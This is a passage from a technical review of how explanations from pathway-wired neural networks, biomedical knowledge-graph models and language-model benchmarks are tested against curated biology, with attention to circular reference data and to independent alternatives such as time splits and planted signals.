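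In 12 of the 15 models there was no significant difference in performance. In the other three (MPVNN, DeepKEGG and PathDNN), the randomised version was significantly better.

| Network | Measure | Real pathways | Randomised pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-NET | AUROC | 0.899 | 0.887 to 0.896 |
| PINNet | AUROC | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| PathGNN | AUROC | 0.693 | 0.687 |
| DeepKEGG | AUROC | 0.892 | 0.897 |
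| PathDNN | R² | 0.801 | 0.806 |
| MPVNN | C-index | 0.632 | 0.645 |

(R² is the share of the variation that a model accounts for, and the C-index is roughly the share of patient pairs whose order of survival it predicts correctly. P-NET has a range because Caranzano and colleagues randomised the links from genes to pathways, the links between pathways, and both.)

The randomised versions did only slightly better, and the average for MPVNN combines very different results across cancers. Random pathways did better in six of ten tumour types, but in liver cancer the real ones scored much higher (0.710 against 0.598). Caranzano and colleagues also repeated the randomisation 30 times for five of the models, which showed that their first result was not due to one chance randomisation.

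They then checked whether the scrambled networks still found known disease genes. In PINNet, which predicts Alzheimer's disease, genes listed in AlzGene, a catalogue of Alzheimer's genes, were significantly important in both the original and scrambled versions (p < 0.001 each). For DeepKEGG, which predicts whether a cancer will return, they compared each version's 100 most important features with a database of tumour-related genes. The original had 21 matches and the scrambled version had 20.

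### Useless pathways or an insensitive benchmark

Caranzano and colleagues conclude that these networks benefit from having few connections, regardless of which connections they are. Their accuracy results support this, at least for prediction. One possible reason is that many genes carry much the same information, so almost any grouping of them works. Bertin and colleagues had similarly found that randomly chosen neighbours predicted a gene's expression almost as well as curated ones. PINNet is weaker evidence than the others because it also has a set of ordinary nodes that receive every gene, so its signals can bypass the pathways.

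The disease-gene results also suggest that the benchmark cannot show whether real pathways make a network's internal workings more faithful to biology. A test that finds 21 matches with real pathways and 20 with scrambled ones would not detect such an improvement even if it existed. Whether or not the pathways help, a developer who reported only the 21 matches might present them as proof that the biological design works, when a network with meaningless pathways would have passed the same test.

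The two counts also do not show that either version found tumour genes better than chance. DeepKEGG's data sets have about 2,000 to 3,600 features. If a fifth of those features were in the tumour database, 100 drawn at random would include about 20.

The Alzheimer's result is more encouraging for explanations of individual genes. Randomising the pathways did not preserve the number of pathways per gene, so a much-studied gene that belongs to many KEGG or Gene Ontology pathways lost that advantage. If Alzheimer's genes still stood out, the expression data is probably the reason, and a simple statistical test on the same data might find them too.

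None of this tests the pathway rankings, which are the main reason to build such a network. Caranzano and colleagues left the network PathCNN out of the comparison of explanations because it explains its predictions with whole pathways, and a scrambled pathway no longer corresponds to a real one. But one could keep the original pathway names after scrambling and see which rank highest. If "cell cycle" ranks highly when its node contains random genes, the node's size or position must be responsible.

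Fortelny and Bock ran a similar test in 2020. When they shuffled the connections of their T cell network, its predictions generally got worse. Yet before they corrected for the nodes' positions in the network, the top nodes of the shuffled networks were about as rich in known T cell regulators as those of the real network. After the correction, the real network's top nodes were among the richest. Some shuffled networks still matched it, but their wiring resembled the original. Fortelny and Bock suggest that these networks had therefore kept some of the original's biology. This is plausible, but the corrected comparison again judges the networks by known regulators.

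### Replies from developers and reviewers

Pedersen, Tesileanu and colleagues (2023) found contrary evidence on accuracy in *Reusability report*. They shuffled P-NET's masks and trained 30 copies each of the real and shuffled networks. The shuffled networks did significantly worse, and the team concluded that the biological information plays an important role. But they used a single test set of 102 patients, so the 30 copies show how much results vary between training runs but not between groups of patients. Caranzano and colleagues drew new patients for each of their 20 runs and found a gap of at most 0.012 for P-NET, smaller than the standard deviation between runs. That does not rule out a small benefit from real pathways.

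P-NET's developers now report results closer to those of Caranzano and colleagues. Glettig and colleagues found that P-NET had the highest median AUROC for prostate cancer, at 0.91, but they describe the performance of a randomly connected network as similar. They instead argue for biological wiring because it made node scores more stable. Across repeated runs, certain pathway nodes consistently scored high in P-NET, while node scores in the random network varied much more. They infer that the consistent nodes represent real biology.

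The experiments with shuffled labels undermine this inference, since P-NET's scores were also reproducible when there was nothing to learn. Reactome's wiring is very uneven, so a well-placed node will score highly in run after run. Random connections spread the signal more evenly, so no node has a lasting advantage. The comparison is also fair only if the random network kept the same connections from run to run. Otherwise each node's connections changed between runs, and its scores were bound to vary. A better comparison would be P-NET trained on shuffled labels.

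*Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning* offers another defence. It concerns networks that model signalling inside cells and, as its title indicates, false connections do limited harm because the network prunes them during training. If this also holds for P-NET, errors in Reactome are less of a concern. But Caranzano and colleagues observed equally good performance when all the gene-to-pathway links were random, which is different from tolerating some false connections among true ones.

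Selby and colleagues are broadly favourable to these networks. They cite Pedersen and colleagues as evidence that biological knowledge helps, and say that the networks often match or outperform fully connected ones. They are more critical of how developers test the networks. Of the 86 papers, 54 compared the proposed model with an ordinary neural network, but only 22 compared it with another biologically informed one. Selby and colleagues judge the existing randomisation studies insufficient, and add that no study has conclusively shown that node activity reflects both the data and the biological wiring.

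### Planted signals and current practice

Miller and colleagues, who include several of P-NET's developers, tested the model without using a catalogue. They took real mutation data from prostate tumours, divided the tumours into two groups at random, and changed how often one gene was mutated in one of the groups, so they knew which gene P-NET should identify. Whenever P-NET predicted the group better than chance, it ranked the altered gene first. This result supports P-NET's gene scores much more strongly than the rediscovery of AR does, though the test involves only one gene at a time and does not cover the pathway nodes.

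In the same paper, Miller and colleagues return to known biology when they analyse real patients. Adding inherited variants to the tumour data did not improve P-NET's predictions, but BRCA2, an established risk gene, rose from 388th to 78th of 4,854 genes, which they count as a better interpretation. They also report that BRCA2 ranked first when P-NET was given only inherited variants, although the network predicted poorly from them. Their simulations had shown that a gene's rank means little when a model performs near chance.

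Other recent papers still rely heavily on the literature. In *Knowledge-driven interpretable neural networks provide mechanistic insight*, Ke and Yu (2026) wired a network from databases of gene and microRNA interactions (microRNAs are short RNA molecules that regulate genes) and trained it to predict whether a breast tumour has the oestrogen receptor. Many of the genes it highlighted already had a published link to the receptor or to tumour growth, which Ke and Yu say makes them more credible. They present two others, HGS and HSP90AA1, which had no direct link to receptor status in the literature, as candidates for further study. Under this approach, almost any highlighted gene counts in the network's favour, either as confirmation or as a possible discovery. Ke and Yu caution that they have not validated each connection experimentally, and they interpret the results as groups of related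 genes.

Banik, Ghafoor and colleagues (2026), in *TRAPS*, compared three pathway-based designs on 2,622 patients with five types of cancer. Before training, they converted each patient's gene expression into scores for 1,706 Reactome pathways, so even the inputs depended on Reactome. One design, GraphPath, predicted which prostate cancer patients had received targeted drugs with an AUROC of 0.92, and Banik and colleagues attribute this result to its links between related pathways. But the three designs also differed in how they processed the scores and in their training settings. Showing that the links were responsible would require retraining GraphPath with the links shuffled.

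## Circularity in knowledge graphs and language models

P-NET's dependence on Reactome is easy to see because its developers built the network from that one database and said so. A knowledge graph may combine dozens of databases that cite the same papers or copy from one another, and a language model may have been trained on all of them. The known biology used to test an explanation can then share a source with the model without anyone intending it.

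### One fact, from paper to answer key

Himmelstein, Lizee and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic integration of biomedical knowledge prioritizes drugs for repurposing*, built the graph Hetionet from 29 public resources and used it to predict which drugs treat which diseases. One example is bupropion, an antidepressant that doctors also prescribe to help people stop smoking. Their list of known treatments lacked this use, but the model ranked bupropion ninth among about 1,500 drugs for nicotine dependence. Part of the support for this prediction came from CHRNA3, a gene for one component of a nicotine receptor. Bupropion binds the receptor, and the gene is associated with nicotine dependence.

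Researchers measured bupropion's binding to this receptor in a laboratory and published the result in a paper. Curators at drug databases read such papers and record each drug's targets. Himmelstein and colleagues combined data from DrugBank, DrugCentral and BindingDB into 11,571 binding edges, one of which joins bupropion to CHRNA3. The model used that edge, and the explanation of its prediction included it.

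Now suppose a DrugMechDB curator wants to record how bupropion helps smokers. The curator opens the drug's DrugBank entry, as DrugMechDB's curators often do, and writes the same receptor into a mechanism path. The explanation then agrees with the answer key, but both may rest on the same paper, in which case their agreement adds no evidence for the finding.

Hetionet makes it possible to check for circularity because its binding edges cite the 10,646 publications they came from, but many other graphs do not record the publications behind their edges.

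A binding edge in Hetionet also omits part of the fact, because it does not record whether the drug activates the protein or blocks it. Of the model's top 100 predictions for epilepsy, 15 were drugs that can cause seizures. An explanation of such a prediction could name the right protein and match an answer key that lists only targets, even though the drug would make the disease worse.

### REx and the path types from Hetionet

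*Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs* takes its ground truth for explanations from the work of Himmelstein and colleagues. The paper presents REx, a program that learns to walk through a graph from a drug to a disease, one edge at a time. At the end of each walk it receives

reward = fidelity × relevance.

Fidelity is 1 if the walk ended at the right disease and 0 if it did not, which is a different thing from faithfulness to a trained model. Relevance is the average information content of the nodes along the path, taken edge by edge. For a node v with deg(v) edges in a graph of |G| edges, the basic version is

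IC(v) = −log(deg(v) / |G|).

In a graph the size of Hetionet, which has 2.25 million edges, a node with 10 edges has an information content of 12.3 (using natural logarithms) and a node with 10,000 edges has 5.4. REx therefore receives a higher reward for paths through sparsely connected nodes. The version its developers chose first groups similar nodes to reduce the effect of study bias and then counts edges separately for each type of relation.

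On Hetionet, REx found 12 types of path. A path type is a sequence of node and edge types, such as "drug binds gene, gene is associated with disease". The paper reports that eight of the 12 were fully consistent with the ground truth, which it describes as "key mechanisms for drug repurposing". It then discusses "the remaining 5", although that would leave four. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, so the share that matched could be from 58% to 67%.

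The more serious problem is where the ground truth came from. Himmelstein and colleagues began with 755 known treatments, which are also the "treats" edges in Hetionet. For each drug–disease pair they measured how common each of 1,206 path types was, using

score = the sum, over all paths of that type, of (the product of the node degrees along the path)^−0.4.

The negative exponent reduces the weight of paths through hubs. They repeated the analysis on rewired graphs, and for 709 path types, the ability to distinguish treatments from non-treatments differed significantly between the real and rewired graphs. Finally, they fitted a logistic regression to the 755 treatments and 29,044 non-treatments, and eleven path types received positive weights.

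The path types were therefore selected by how well they fit the known treatments in Hetionet, and REx also learns from Hetionet's "treats" edges. The match shows that two quite different algorithms find similar regularities when given the same graph and the same kind of training signal. This is mildly reassuring about the regularities, but it is not independent evidence that REx's paths are mechanisms.

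Many of the 11 are not mechanisms in the ordinary sense. Seven pass through another "treats" edge. The one with the largest weight connects a drug to a disease because a second drug binds the same protein and treats that disease. Another relies on the two drugs having the same side effects. These are sensible reasons to suspect that a drug will work. Himmelstein and colleagues suggest that shared side effects could point to a shared mechanism, but the path does not include that mechanism.

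It is also unclear how hard the test was, because the main text of the REx paper doesn't list which path types counted as matches. If all 709 counted, a path type picked at random would match 59% of the time, and eight or more of 12 would match by chance in about 40% of attempts. If only the 11 counted, 12 random picks would produce about 0.1 matches on average, so eight would need an explanation, and the shared training signal would be an obvious one.

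Most of the unmatched types differ from accepted ones only in having "palliates" where the ground truth has "treats", and the REx paper describes the two as similar in meaning. Himmelstein and colleagues had separated them because they wanted the model to learn from drugs that change the biology of a disease rather than ones that only relieve its symptoms. They asked physicians to sort 1,388 candidate treatments on this basis, and the first two physicians disagreed on 444. The boundary is therefore not sharp, but a path through "palliates" supports a weaker claim about mechanism than one through "treats".

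The path types do predict treatments outside the original list. The full model reached an AUROC of 0.974 on the 755 known treatments, 0.855 on further treatments from DrugCentral and 0.700 on drug uses in clinical trials. This is evidence that the patterns generalise, though less well than the first figure suggests. The later review *From benchmark accuracy to pharmacological credibility* goes further, describing Hetionet's path types as having "aligned with known biology", which readers could easily take as independent confirmation.

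*Hetnet connectivity search provides rapid insights into how biomedical entities are related* describes a way to choose path types in Hetionet without any list of known treatments. The method selects path types that occur between two nodes more often than the nodes' degrees alone would predict. A ground truth chosen this way would avoid the circularity that comes from using known treatments, but it would still depend on the edges in Hetionet.

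### The other evidence for REx

The REx paper also reports that REx's paths have higher information content than those of two earlier path-finders, MINERVA and PoLo. REx was trained to maximise this quantity and the other two were not, so the comparison mainly shows that the training worked.

A better argument for rewarding relevance is that preferring sparsely connected nodes can help REx find the right disease. When the developers removed relevance from the reward, the mean reciprocal rank of the correct disease fell from 0.427 to 0.392 on Hetionet and from 0.278 to 0.244 on the OREGANO graph, but stayed at 0.376 on PrimeKG. The benefit on Hetionet depends on the exact formula. REx scored 0.391 with the basic information content and 0.370 with grouped nodes but no separation by relation, which is no better than leaving relevance out.

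Two life-science graduates also compared REx's explanations with MINERVA's for 10 randomly chosen predictions, rating each explanation from 1 to 5. Overall, the ratings favoured REx for all 10 predictions. If the two systems were equally good, this would happen about once in 1,000 trials, so the preference is probably real. But the graduates were rating their satisfaction and could consult any references, so a familiar explanation would score well whether or not it was the reason for the prediction.

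One of REx's explanations concerns vincristine for blood cancers. It includes the facts that vincristine treats cancer of the lymphatic system and that both this cancer and blood cancers are associated with the gene TIA1. The developers found support for these links in the literature. But the routes they discuss omit the fact that vincristine stops tumour cells dividing by disrupting their internal scaffolding. Checking each link against the literature cannot reveal that the explanation has missed this mechanism.

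### When the answer key is part of the graph

Sometimes a knowledge graph's sources include a benchmark. Every Cure is a nonprofit that looks for new uses for existing drugs, partly by using a large knowledge graph. Its *KG Primary Knowledge Sources* lists DrugMechDB among the graph's sources, alongside DrugBank, Reactome and Hetionet. It also lists repoDB, a collection of successful and failed drug uses whose stated purpose is to benchmark repurposing methods.

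Every Cure's *Attribution* describes these primary sources as part of the knowledge graphs "used for pair prediction", meaning predicting which drugs treat which diseases. It does not say whether the developers remove DrugMechDB's edges before they train a model, so it does not show that any particular model has learned from them. Every Cure also keeps separate lists of known drug–disease pairs for evaluation. But if someone trains a model on the whole graph and then scores its explanations against DrugMechDB, an explainer could return a curator's path simply because the path was in the input.

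Removing the edges labelled "DrugMechDB" might not be enough. Every Cure's *First-level Knowledge Sources* names the larger graphs from which the project draws its data. One is RTX-KG2, on which Ma and colleagues trained KGML-xDTD. It contains DrugBank and Reactome, and Hetionet also contains DrugBank. RTX-KG2 also includes SemMedDB, whose software has extracted more than 130 million statements from the abstracts of medical papers. The same fact about a drug's target could therefore enter the data three times, from DrugBank, Hetionet and the abstract of the original paper. If a developer deletes one copy, the model can still learn from the others.

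### Language models that write, select and judge

One can in principle search a graph for the duplicates, but a language model does not keep a list of its training documents, and few developers publish their training data. Much of the material behind the catalogues is public, including the abstracts, the Wikipedia articles and DrugMechDB's code repository.

Suppose two link predictors both recommend benazepril for high blood pressure. One relies on the edge between benazepril and the enzyme ACE, while the other has learned only that benazepril resembles other blood-pressure drugs. A researcher asks a language model to explain each prediction. Because the model's training text often states that benazepril inhibits ACE, it writes the same textbook account for both. The account fully matches DrugMechDB but wrongly describes how the second predictor works.

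A language model that selects paths instead of writing them can only choose edges that exist in the graph. But it can still choose edges that follow a record it memorized. TESSERA, for example, uses GPT-4.1's probabilities to decide which edges to explore first. If GPT-4.1 was trained on the DrugMechDB records, a path that matches them may reflect memorization as much as search.

A third language model may then grade the result. If it is given the reference explanation, it can compare the two texts, but it will tend to repeat the reference's errors and omissions. Without a reference, it must rely on its training data and may favor familiar explanations. In the benazepril example, either kind of judge would give both explanations full marks. To find the false one, a judge would need evidence about the predictors, such as how their scores respond when the researcher deletes the ACE edge.

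### PertReason: recall of reference edges as "faithfulness"

*PertReason* (Kim, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on experiments in which a drug or a genetic intervention disturbs cells. Each question names a cell type, an intervention and a gene. The model must predict whether the gene's expression rises, falls or stays the same, and list the chain of interactions responsible.

Kim and colleagues built the reference chains from OmniPath, a graph of signalling between proteins. Their software gives less weight to edges between genes that the cell type barely expresses, then searches for up to four paths from the intervention to the gene. It keeps a path if its signs fit the experimental result. Suppose an intervention silences gene A, which inhibits B, which activates C. Silencing A raises B's activity, which raises C, so the software keeps the path if C went up. The path is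 a possible explanation of the result, but other paths with the same overall sign would fit equally well.

A biologist checked 160 of these references against the literature and judged 58% supported, 39% uncertain and 3% unsupported. The literature supported every necessary edge for only 26%.

Kim and colleagues measure "mechanistic faithfulness" partly by edge recall, the share of reference edges that the model lists. In this report's terms, edge recall measures biological agreement, because it does not test whether the model's answer depends on the edges it lists. The difference matters for their results because they ran the models both with and without candidate paths in the prompt.

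| Model | Accuracy without paths | Accuracy with paths | Edge recall without paths | Edge recall with paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.343 | 0.364 | 0.135 | 0.840 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.440 | 0.437 | 0.225 | 0.823 |
| PertReasonLM | 0.695 | 0.704 | 0.392 | 0.979 |

(Accuracy is averaged over the three possible answers, so guessing scores 0.333. GPT-5.6 Sol answered a smaller sample of 1,991 questions. PertReasonLM is a version of Qwen3-4B that Kim and colleagues trained for this task.)

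Adding the paths to the prompt greatly raised edge recall but hardly changed accuracy, probably because the models copied the paths. The candidate paths come from the same graph and search as the references, and the main difference is that only the references were filtered by the experimental result. With paths in the prompt, Qwen3-4B gave a connected chain containing at least half of the reference edges but the wrong answer in 56% of cases. If it had worked out its answers from the chains, it should have done better, because the signs in the reference fit the correct answer.

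The models may still use the paths to some extent. Average accuracy can stay the same if the paths correct some answers and make others wrong. When Kim and colleagues supplied only the reference paths, the accuracy of an earlier version of PertReasonLM rose from 0.681 to 0.792. Those paths reveal part of the answer, because the filter had used the experimental result, but the model must have used them to improve. A more direct test would be to reverse one sign in a supplied path and check whether the answer reverses too.

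PertReasonLM's training also contributed to its high recall. In the last stage, 20% of the reward depended on recovering reference edges. The test questions use different interventions or cell types from the training questions, but two interventions can act through the same later steps, so some edges probably occur in both training and test references. This would help explain why PertReasonLM recalls 39% of the edges without any paths in the prompt, compared with 14% for the model it was built from.

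Kim and colleagues call the references proxies for the mechanism and warn that a valid alternative route may score poorly. They also compared their automatic scores with separate, rule-based judgements of biological support, made without knowing which model had produced each chain. Edge recall agreed well with these judgements, but similarity of Gene Ontology functions was slightly negatively correlated with them, so shared annotations may not be good evidence that an explanation is correct.

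### BIOME-Bench: one model in several roles

*BIOME-Bench* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) took its references directly from papers. The team searched for abstracts on 240 KEGG pathways, 80 each for humans, mice and rats. A language model scored each abstract for relevance, and a language model then wrote a short account of the mechanism and listed the interactions for each abstract that passed. Two biologists working on the project checked 50 of the results against the abstracts and accepted them all. With a sample this small, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

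The main task gives a model the pathway's description and a list of molecules, some with their states, such as "expression reduced". The model must explain how the molecules interact. Wei and colleagues use Qwen3-32B, which is also one of the ten models they compare, to grade the 1,347 answers against the references and to identify which reference interactions each answer covers.

As a judge, Qwen3-32B gave itself the lowest marks of all ten models for causal reasoning and factuality, so it did not obviously favour its own answers. But when it identified which interactions each answer covered, its own answers had the highest coverage, at 45.4%, against 37.5% for GPT-5.2. It may find interactions easier to recognise in its own wording. Wei and colleagues offer a more general explanation, that coverage rewards breadth and closeness to the reference's phrasing more than sound reasoning. A second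 extractor from another developer would help to decide between these explanations.

They tested the judge on paraphrases of the references, which scored 4.89 out of 5 on average, and on versions with the wrong molecules or interactions, which scored 2.82. The judge can therefore detect many departures from the reference. The test did not include correct explanations that differ from the reference, which are the harder case for a benchmark built on one paper per question.

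It is also hard to tell from BIOME-Bench whether a model is reasoning or remembering. In one example, a drug blocks the protein SGK1, which reduces the activity of STAT3 and then of MYCL, and so impairs the formation of cells that break down bone. A model could work this out from the molecules and states in the question, or it could remember it from the paper. Wei and colleagues report one average per model across all the papers, without separating them by date. The models have not memorised everything, because in a second task, naming the type of interaction between two molecules, the best of them was right only 55% of the time. Some of those errors are differences of wording, such as "activates" where the reference answer has the vaguer "regulates".

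### Testing whether a model has memorised a catalogue

Of the tests in these two benchmarks, PertReason without paths in the prompt comes closest to measuring memorisation. Low recall there is ambiguous because a model could have learned thousands of OmniPath's edges and still fail to predict which of many possible routes the search had picked. High recall would also be ambiguous, since a model can learn that benazepril inhibits ACE from sources other than DrugMechDB.

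A better test would use details that a catalogue contains but biology does not require. For example, DrugMechDB's record for bromocriptine places dopamine after its own receptors, an order that a pharmacologist writing from general knowledge would be unlikely to choose. If a language model reproduces that order without the record in its prompt, it was probably trained on the record or something copied from it. Researchers could collect a few hundred such details and compare how readily a model completes the real record and an equally accurate rewording. If the model consistently completed the real records more readily, that would suggest it had memorised the reference answers. Researchers could run the same test on any model they planned to use as a judge.

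## Reference evidence that is independent of the model

An answer key is independent of a model if its facts were not used to build, train or explain that model. The same key can be fair for one model and circular for another. DrugMechDB is a reasonable test of a predictor that learned only from gene expression, but a poor test of a language model that may have memorised it. To get an independent key, researchers can remove the shared facts, wait for new ones, create data with a known answer, or run an experiment.

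### Excluding shared records

Suppose developers train a link predictor on a large knowledge graph and want to score its explanations against an answer key of 500 drug targets. For each target, they look up the publications behind the key's entry and behind every edge in the graph that records the same fact. If the key and the graph rely on a shared publication for 380 targets, the developers can delete those targets from the key without retraining anything, but only 120 remain. If the explainer finds 30% of the remaining targets, the standard error is 4.2 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the full key. The 120 are also unlikely to be typical, because a fact missing from every source of a large graph is probably recent, obscure or disputed.

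Developers could instead keep known facts as reference evidence and delete them from the training data. *BioGraph* (2011), which ranks genes for a disease, was tested this way on 627 genes known to cause 29 diseases. Before testing each gene, its developers removed the gene's link to the disease from their knowledge base. For an earlier tool, *G2D* (2005), the deletion was much broader. For each of 100 diseases with a known gene, its developers removed every reference in MEDLINE, a database of medical papers, that matched the disease's name or a synonym.

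Deleting one edge leaves the gene's other entries in place, including those that exist only because someone had linked the gene to the disease. Deleting the disease's papers removes many of these entries too, though not those from papers that describe the gene's function without naming the disease. To test an explainer this way, developers also have to retrain the model on the reduced data, so the explanations they test come from a slightly different model than the one they intend to use.

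Allemailem and colleagues set out four requirements for comparing an explanation with an outside database. Researchers should exclude every record used to build, train or tune the model, and describe how they did it. They should match entities and relations by meaning, using explicit identifiers, rather than by name. They should use more than one database, and they should check how much the explanation overlaps with the databases compared with degree-matched random subgraphs. Using several databases compensates for gaps in any one of them, but it adds little independence if they all cite the same papers.

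A team can also check the literature by hand. Gaudelet, Malod-Dognin and colleagues (2019), in *Unveiling new disease, pathway, and gene associations via multi-scale neural networks*, trained a neural network wired according to the Reactome pathway database on gene expression from 4,788 patients with 83 diseases. They took its ten strongest gene–disease links that were missing from the database DisGeNET and searched for supporting papers that had not used the same patient data. They found support for seven.

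This is stricter than accepting any paper, but it does not remove Reactome's influence on the network. Six of the ten genes, including UBB and PSMB2, help tag and break down unwanted proteins. Reactome places these genes in many pathways, so the network's structure alone may have favoured them. It is also unclear how often the same search would succeed for random pairs of well-studied genes and diseases. If it found papers for five of ten such pairs, a result of seven of ten would not be impressive.

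Excluding reference evidence that overlaps with the training data works only if someone can trace that data, which rules out most language models. Exclusion also doesn't change which genes researchers chose to study, so a reference set can share no papers with the training data and still favour the same genes.

### Holding out by time

With a time split, researchers do not have to trace each fact. They choose a cut-off date, train the model on data from before it, and score the explanations only against facts first reported after it.

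The date assigned to a fact can make it look newer than it is. *Temporal trends in evidence supporting novel drug target discovery* (2025) reports dates for 99% of the 28 million pieces of evidence in Open Targets. Some are the dates of the original publication, patent or study, and others are the dates on which a curator deposited the entry. Suppose a paper linked a gene to a disease in 2015 and a curator recorded the link in 2021. With a 2018 cut-off, the curation date would make the link look new, even though a model trained on earlier literature could have learned it from the 2015 paper.

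*InterFeat* (Ofer, Linial and Shahaf, 2026) applied a time split to features that a model or a statistical test had selected. It searched the health records of about 370,000 adults in the UK Biobank for features, such as a blood measurement or a medication, that help predict a disease. A feature passed if it had a p-value below 0.2, enough mutual information with the disease, or a high enough importance score from an explainer such as SHAP. The test covered eight diseases and about 11,200 features, with a cut-off in 2011. Up to 21% of the features that passed first appeared in the literature on the disease after the cut-off.

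This is encouraging, but the filter was lenient. A p-value threshold of 0.2 alone lets through about one in five irrelevant features. The 21% would be stronger evidence for the selection method if far fewer of the rejected features had entered the literature after 2011. A feature could also pass without a high SHAP score, so the 21% doesn't measure SHAP's contribution.

In *Hakken*, Besold, Akujuobi and colleagues (2026) used time splits to test a system that predicts new relations between biomedical concepts and explains them with paths through a graph of published findings. In one test, they trained the system on relations first reported by 2020 and tested it on later ones. In others, they set the cut-off at 1990, 2000 or 2010 and measured recall in two-year steps over the following decade. Recall averaged over relation types fell by only 8% from the earliest period to the latest. When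 they replaced each score with one drawn at random from the model's scores for the same relation type, recall was much lower, about 0.24 in the early periods.

They point out that precision has no clear meaning in a time-split test, because a relation that nobody has reported yet may still be true. The test therefore gives better evidence about what an explainer finds than about what it gets wrong.

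Hakken includes a language model released in May 2024. Besold and colleagues gave it only sentences published before the cut-off, but the model's training text may include later papers. They call such leakage very unlikely, which is hard to accept for a 1990 cut-off. However, an earlier version of the system without a language model did about as well in the 2020 test, with an average F1 score across relation types of 51.0%, compared with 51.2% for Hakken. Leakage therefore probably doesn't account for most of the result.

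These tests evaluate Hakken's predictions rather than its explanations. Its paths consist of edges already in the graph, so each step predates the cut-off. A time-split test of the paths would need mechanisms that researchers worked out later, such as new evidence that a drug treats a disease through a particular chain of known steps.

Research fashion can also bias an evaluation that uses a time split, because Phan and colleagues found that much-studied proteins tend to stay much-studied. Suppose researchers link 500 of 20,000 genes to a disease after the cut-off, and 300 of them are among the 1,000 genes that were already the most studied. An explainer that picks 50 of those 1,000 genes at random will have a precision of 30% on average, compared with 2.5% for random genes, a twelvefold enrichment without any information from the model. A fair comparison therefore includes a ranking of genes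 by their number of publications before the cut-off.

New facts also accumulate slowly. *Benchmarker* (Fine, Pers and colleagues, 2018) mentions an evaluation of gene-ranking tools that collected 42 new links between genes and traits in six months. If one tool found 21 of these links and another found 25, a gap at least that large would arise by chance more than a third of the time, assuming the two results are independent. *A large-scale benchmark of gene prioritization methods* (Guala and Sonnhammer, 2017) also considers such benchmarks too small to separate tools. It instead hid some members of Gene Ontology groups and tested whether tools could find them again through FunCoup, a network of functionally related genes. Fine and colleagues object that this may measure how closely the Gene Ontology and FunCoup are related, rather than how well the tools find genes that cause disease.

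### Genetic data in place of a gene list

Benchmarker, the method that Fine and colleagues propose, doesn't use a list of known genes at all. It uses genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of many people at millions of positions and record which variants are more common in people with a trait. These studies cover the whole genome, so their results depend much less than a curated list on which genes biologists find interesting. But a region with a strong signal usually contains several genes, and researchers use prioritisation tools to choose among them. Benchmarker tests such a tool in five steps:

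1. Remove one chromosome from the association data.
2. Let the tool rank the genes on that chromosome, using the association data from the others.
3. Take the top 10% of these genes and mark every variant within 50,000 DNA letters of them.
4. Repeat this for all 22 non-sex chromosomes and pool the marked variants.
5. Use the complete association data to estimate how much the marked variants contribute to the trait's heritability, which is the share of its variation that genetic differences account for.

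The score is

normalised τ = τ / (h² / M),

where τ is the extra heritability per marked variant, h² the total heritability and M the number of variants. The calculation of τ allows for 53 other properties of a variant, such as lying in a part of a gene that codes for protein, and for being near any gene. A score of 0 means that the tool's choices add nothing beyond these properties. A score of 1 means that each marked variant adds as much heritability as an average variant has in total. Holding out whole chromosomes is necessary because neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so their signals are correlated.

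Fine and colleagues applied this to 20 traits, including height, schizophrenia and cholesterol levels. They ran the tool DEPICT with three sources of gene information, one based on gene sets and two on expression in different tissues. The three versions scored about equally well but selected quite different genes. The roughly 1,200 genes selected by at least two versions scored significantly higher than the 2,300 selected by only one (p = 0.00014 across 16 traits). For most brain-related traits, the difference was not significant.

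Fine and colleagues also compared DEPICT with another tool, MAGMA, using six definitions of which genes belong to a gene set. For all six, the genes that both tools selected carried significantly more heritability than those that only one selected. Although they do not generally endorse lists of known genes, they then checked the results for height against 277 genes known to cause disorders of skeletal growth. These genes were significantly more common among the genes that both tools selected for only three of the six definitions, and slightly rarer for one. A benchmark based on the list could therefore have led to a different conclusion from one based on heritability. The two results are not fully comparable, though, because the list covers one trait and the heritability result combines 16.

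Other studies have also replaced curated lists with association data. *Mantis-ml* (2020) tested its gene rankings against studies of rare variants, to avoid what it calls a "circular feedback loop" between a tool's inputs and the reference data used to test it. *Evaluation of input data modality choices on functional gene embeddings* compared numerical summaries of genes built from different kinds of data. It warns that human-curated lists may have inflated the scores of summaries that included evidence from the literature. When the task was to predict rare-variant associations in the UK Biobank, every summary performed better than chance, but none was significantly better than the others. There were few positive genes to learn from, so the comparison could have missed real differences.

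Removing a chromosome from the association data does not remove information about it from a tool's other inputs, although Fine and colleagues describe their strategy as "obviously unbiased". For example, an earlier association study may have pointed to a gene on chromosome 1, after which a laboratory worked out the gene's function and a curator added it to a gene set. A tool that uses this gene set still has that information when chromosome 1 is left out of the association data. The method also needs very large studies, and Fine and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss small differences between tools. It scores groups of genes rather than single genes, and a variant near one gene may act on another gene further away.

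Benchmarker is a suitable test of an explainer when the claim is that the highlighted genes influence a trait. It would be a poor test of the tumour classifier's explainer, which could score close to zero for correctly reporting that the classifier relies on the cell-division genes.

### Planting the signal

Synthetic data provides a reference explanation without any catalogue. Suppose a researcher generates 20,000 random DNA sequences of 200 letters, inserts the pattern GATAAG into half of them, and trains a network to recognise the sequences that contain it. The reference explanation is the six inserted letters. The pattern also occurs by chance in nearly 5% of the other sequences, so the researcher has to replace those.

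Even then, the network may not use all six letters. The shorter pattern ATAAG occurs in every sequence with the insertion and in only about 13% of the others, so a network that detects only this pattern will classify about 93% of the sequences correctly. A faithful explainer will omit the G and receive a lower score. The problem is worse if the label depends on two patterns that always occur together, because the network can classify the sequences using only one of them. The researcher can prevent this by adding sequences that contain one pattern without the other and labelling them negative.

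In 2023, Agarwal and colleagues released GraphXAI, a toolkit whose generator, ShapeGGen, applies the same idea to graphs. ShapeGGen plants small shapes in a graph and labels each node by how many are in its immediate neighbourhood. The user can also plant a shortcut, by adding a feature and setting how strongly it correlates with the label, and then check whether an explainer exposes it. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a weak model may rely on something other than the planted shapes. A generator can limit the shortcuts in the data, but it cannot determine what a network learns, as Fontanesi and colleagues found with other synthetic graphs.

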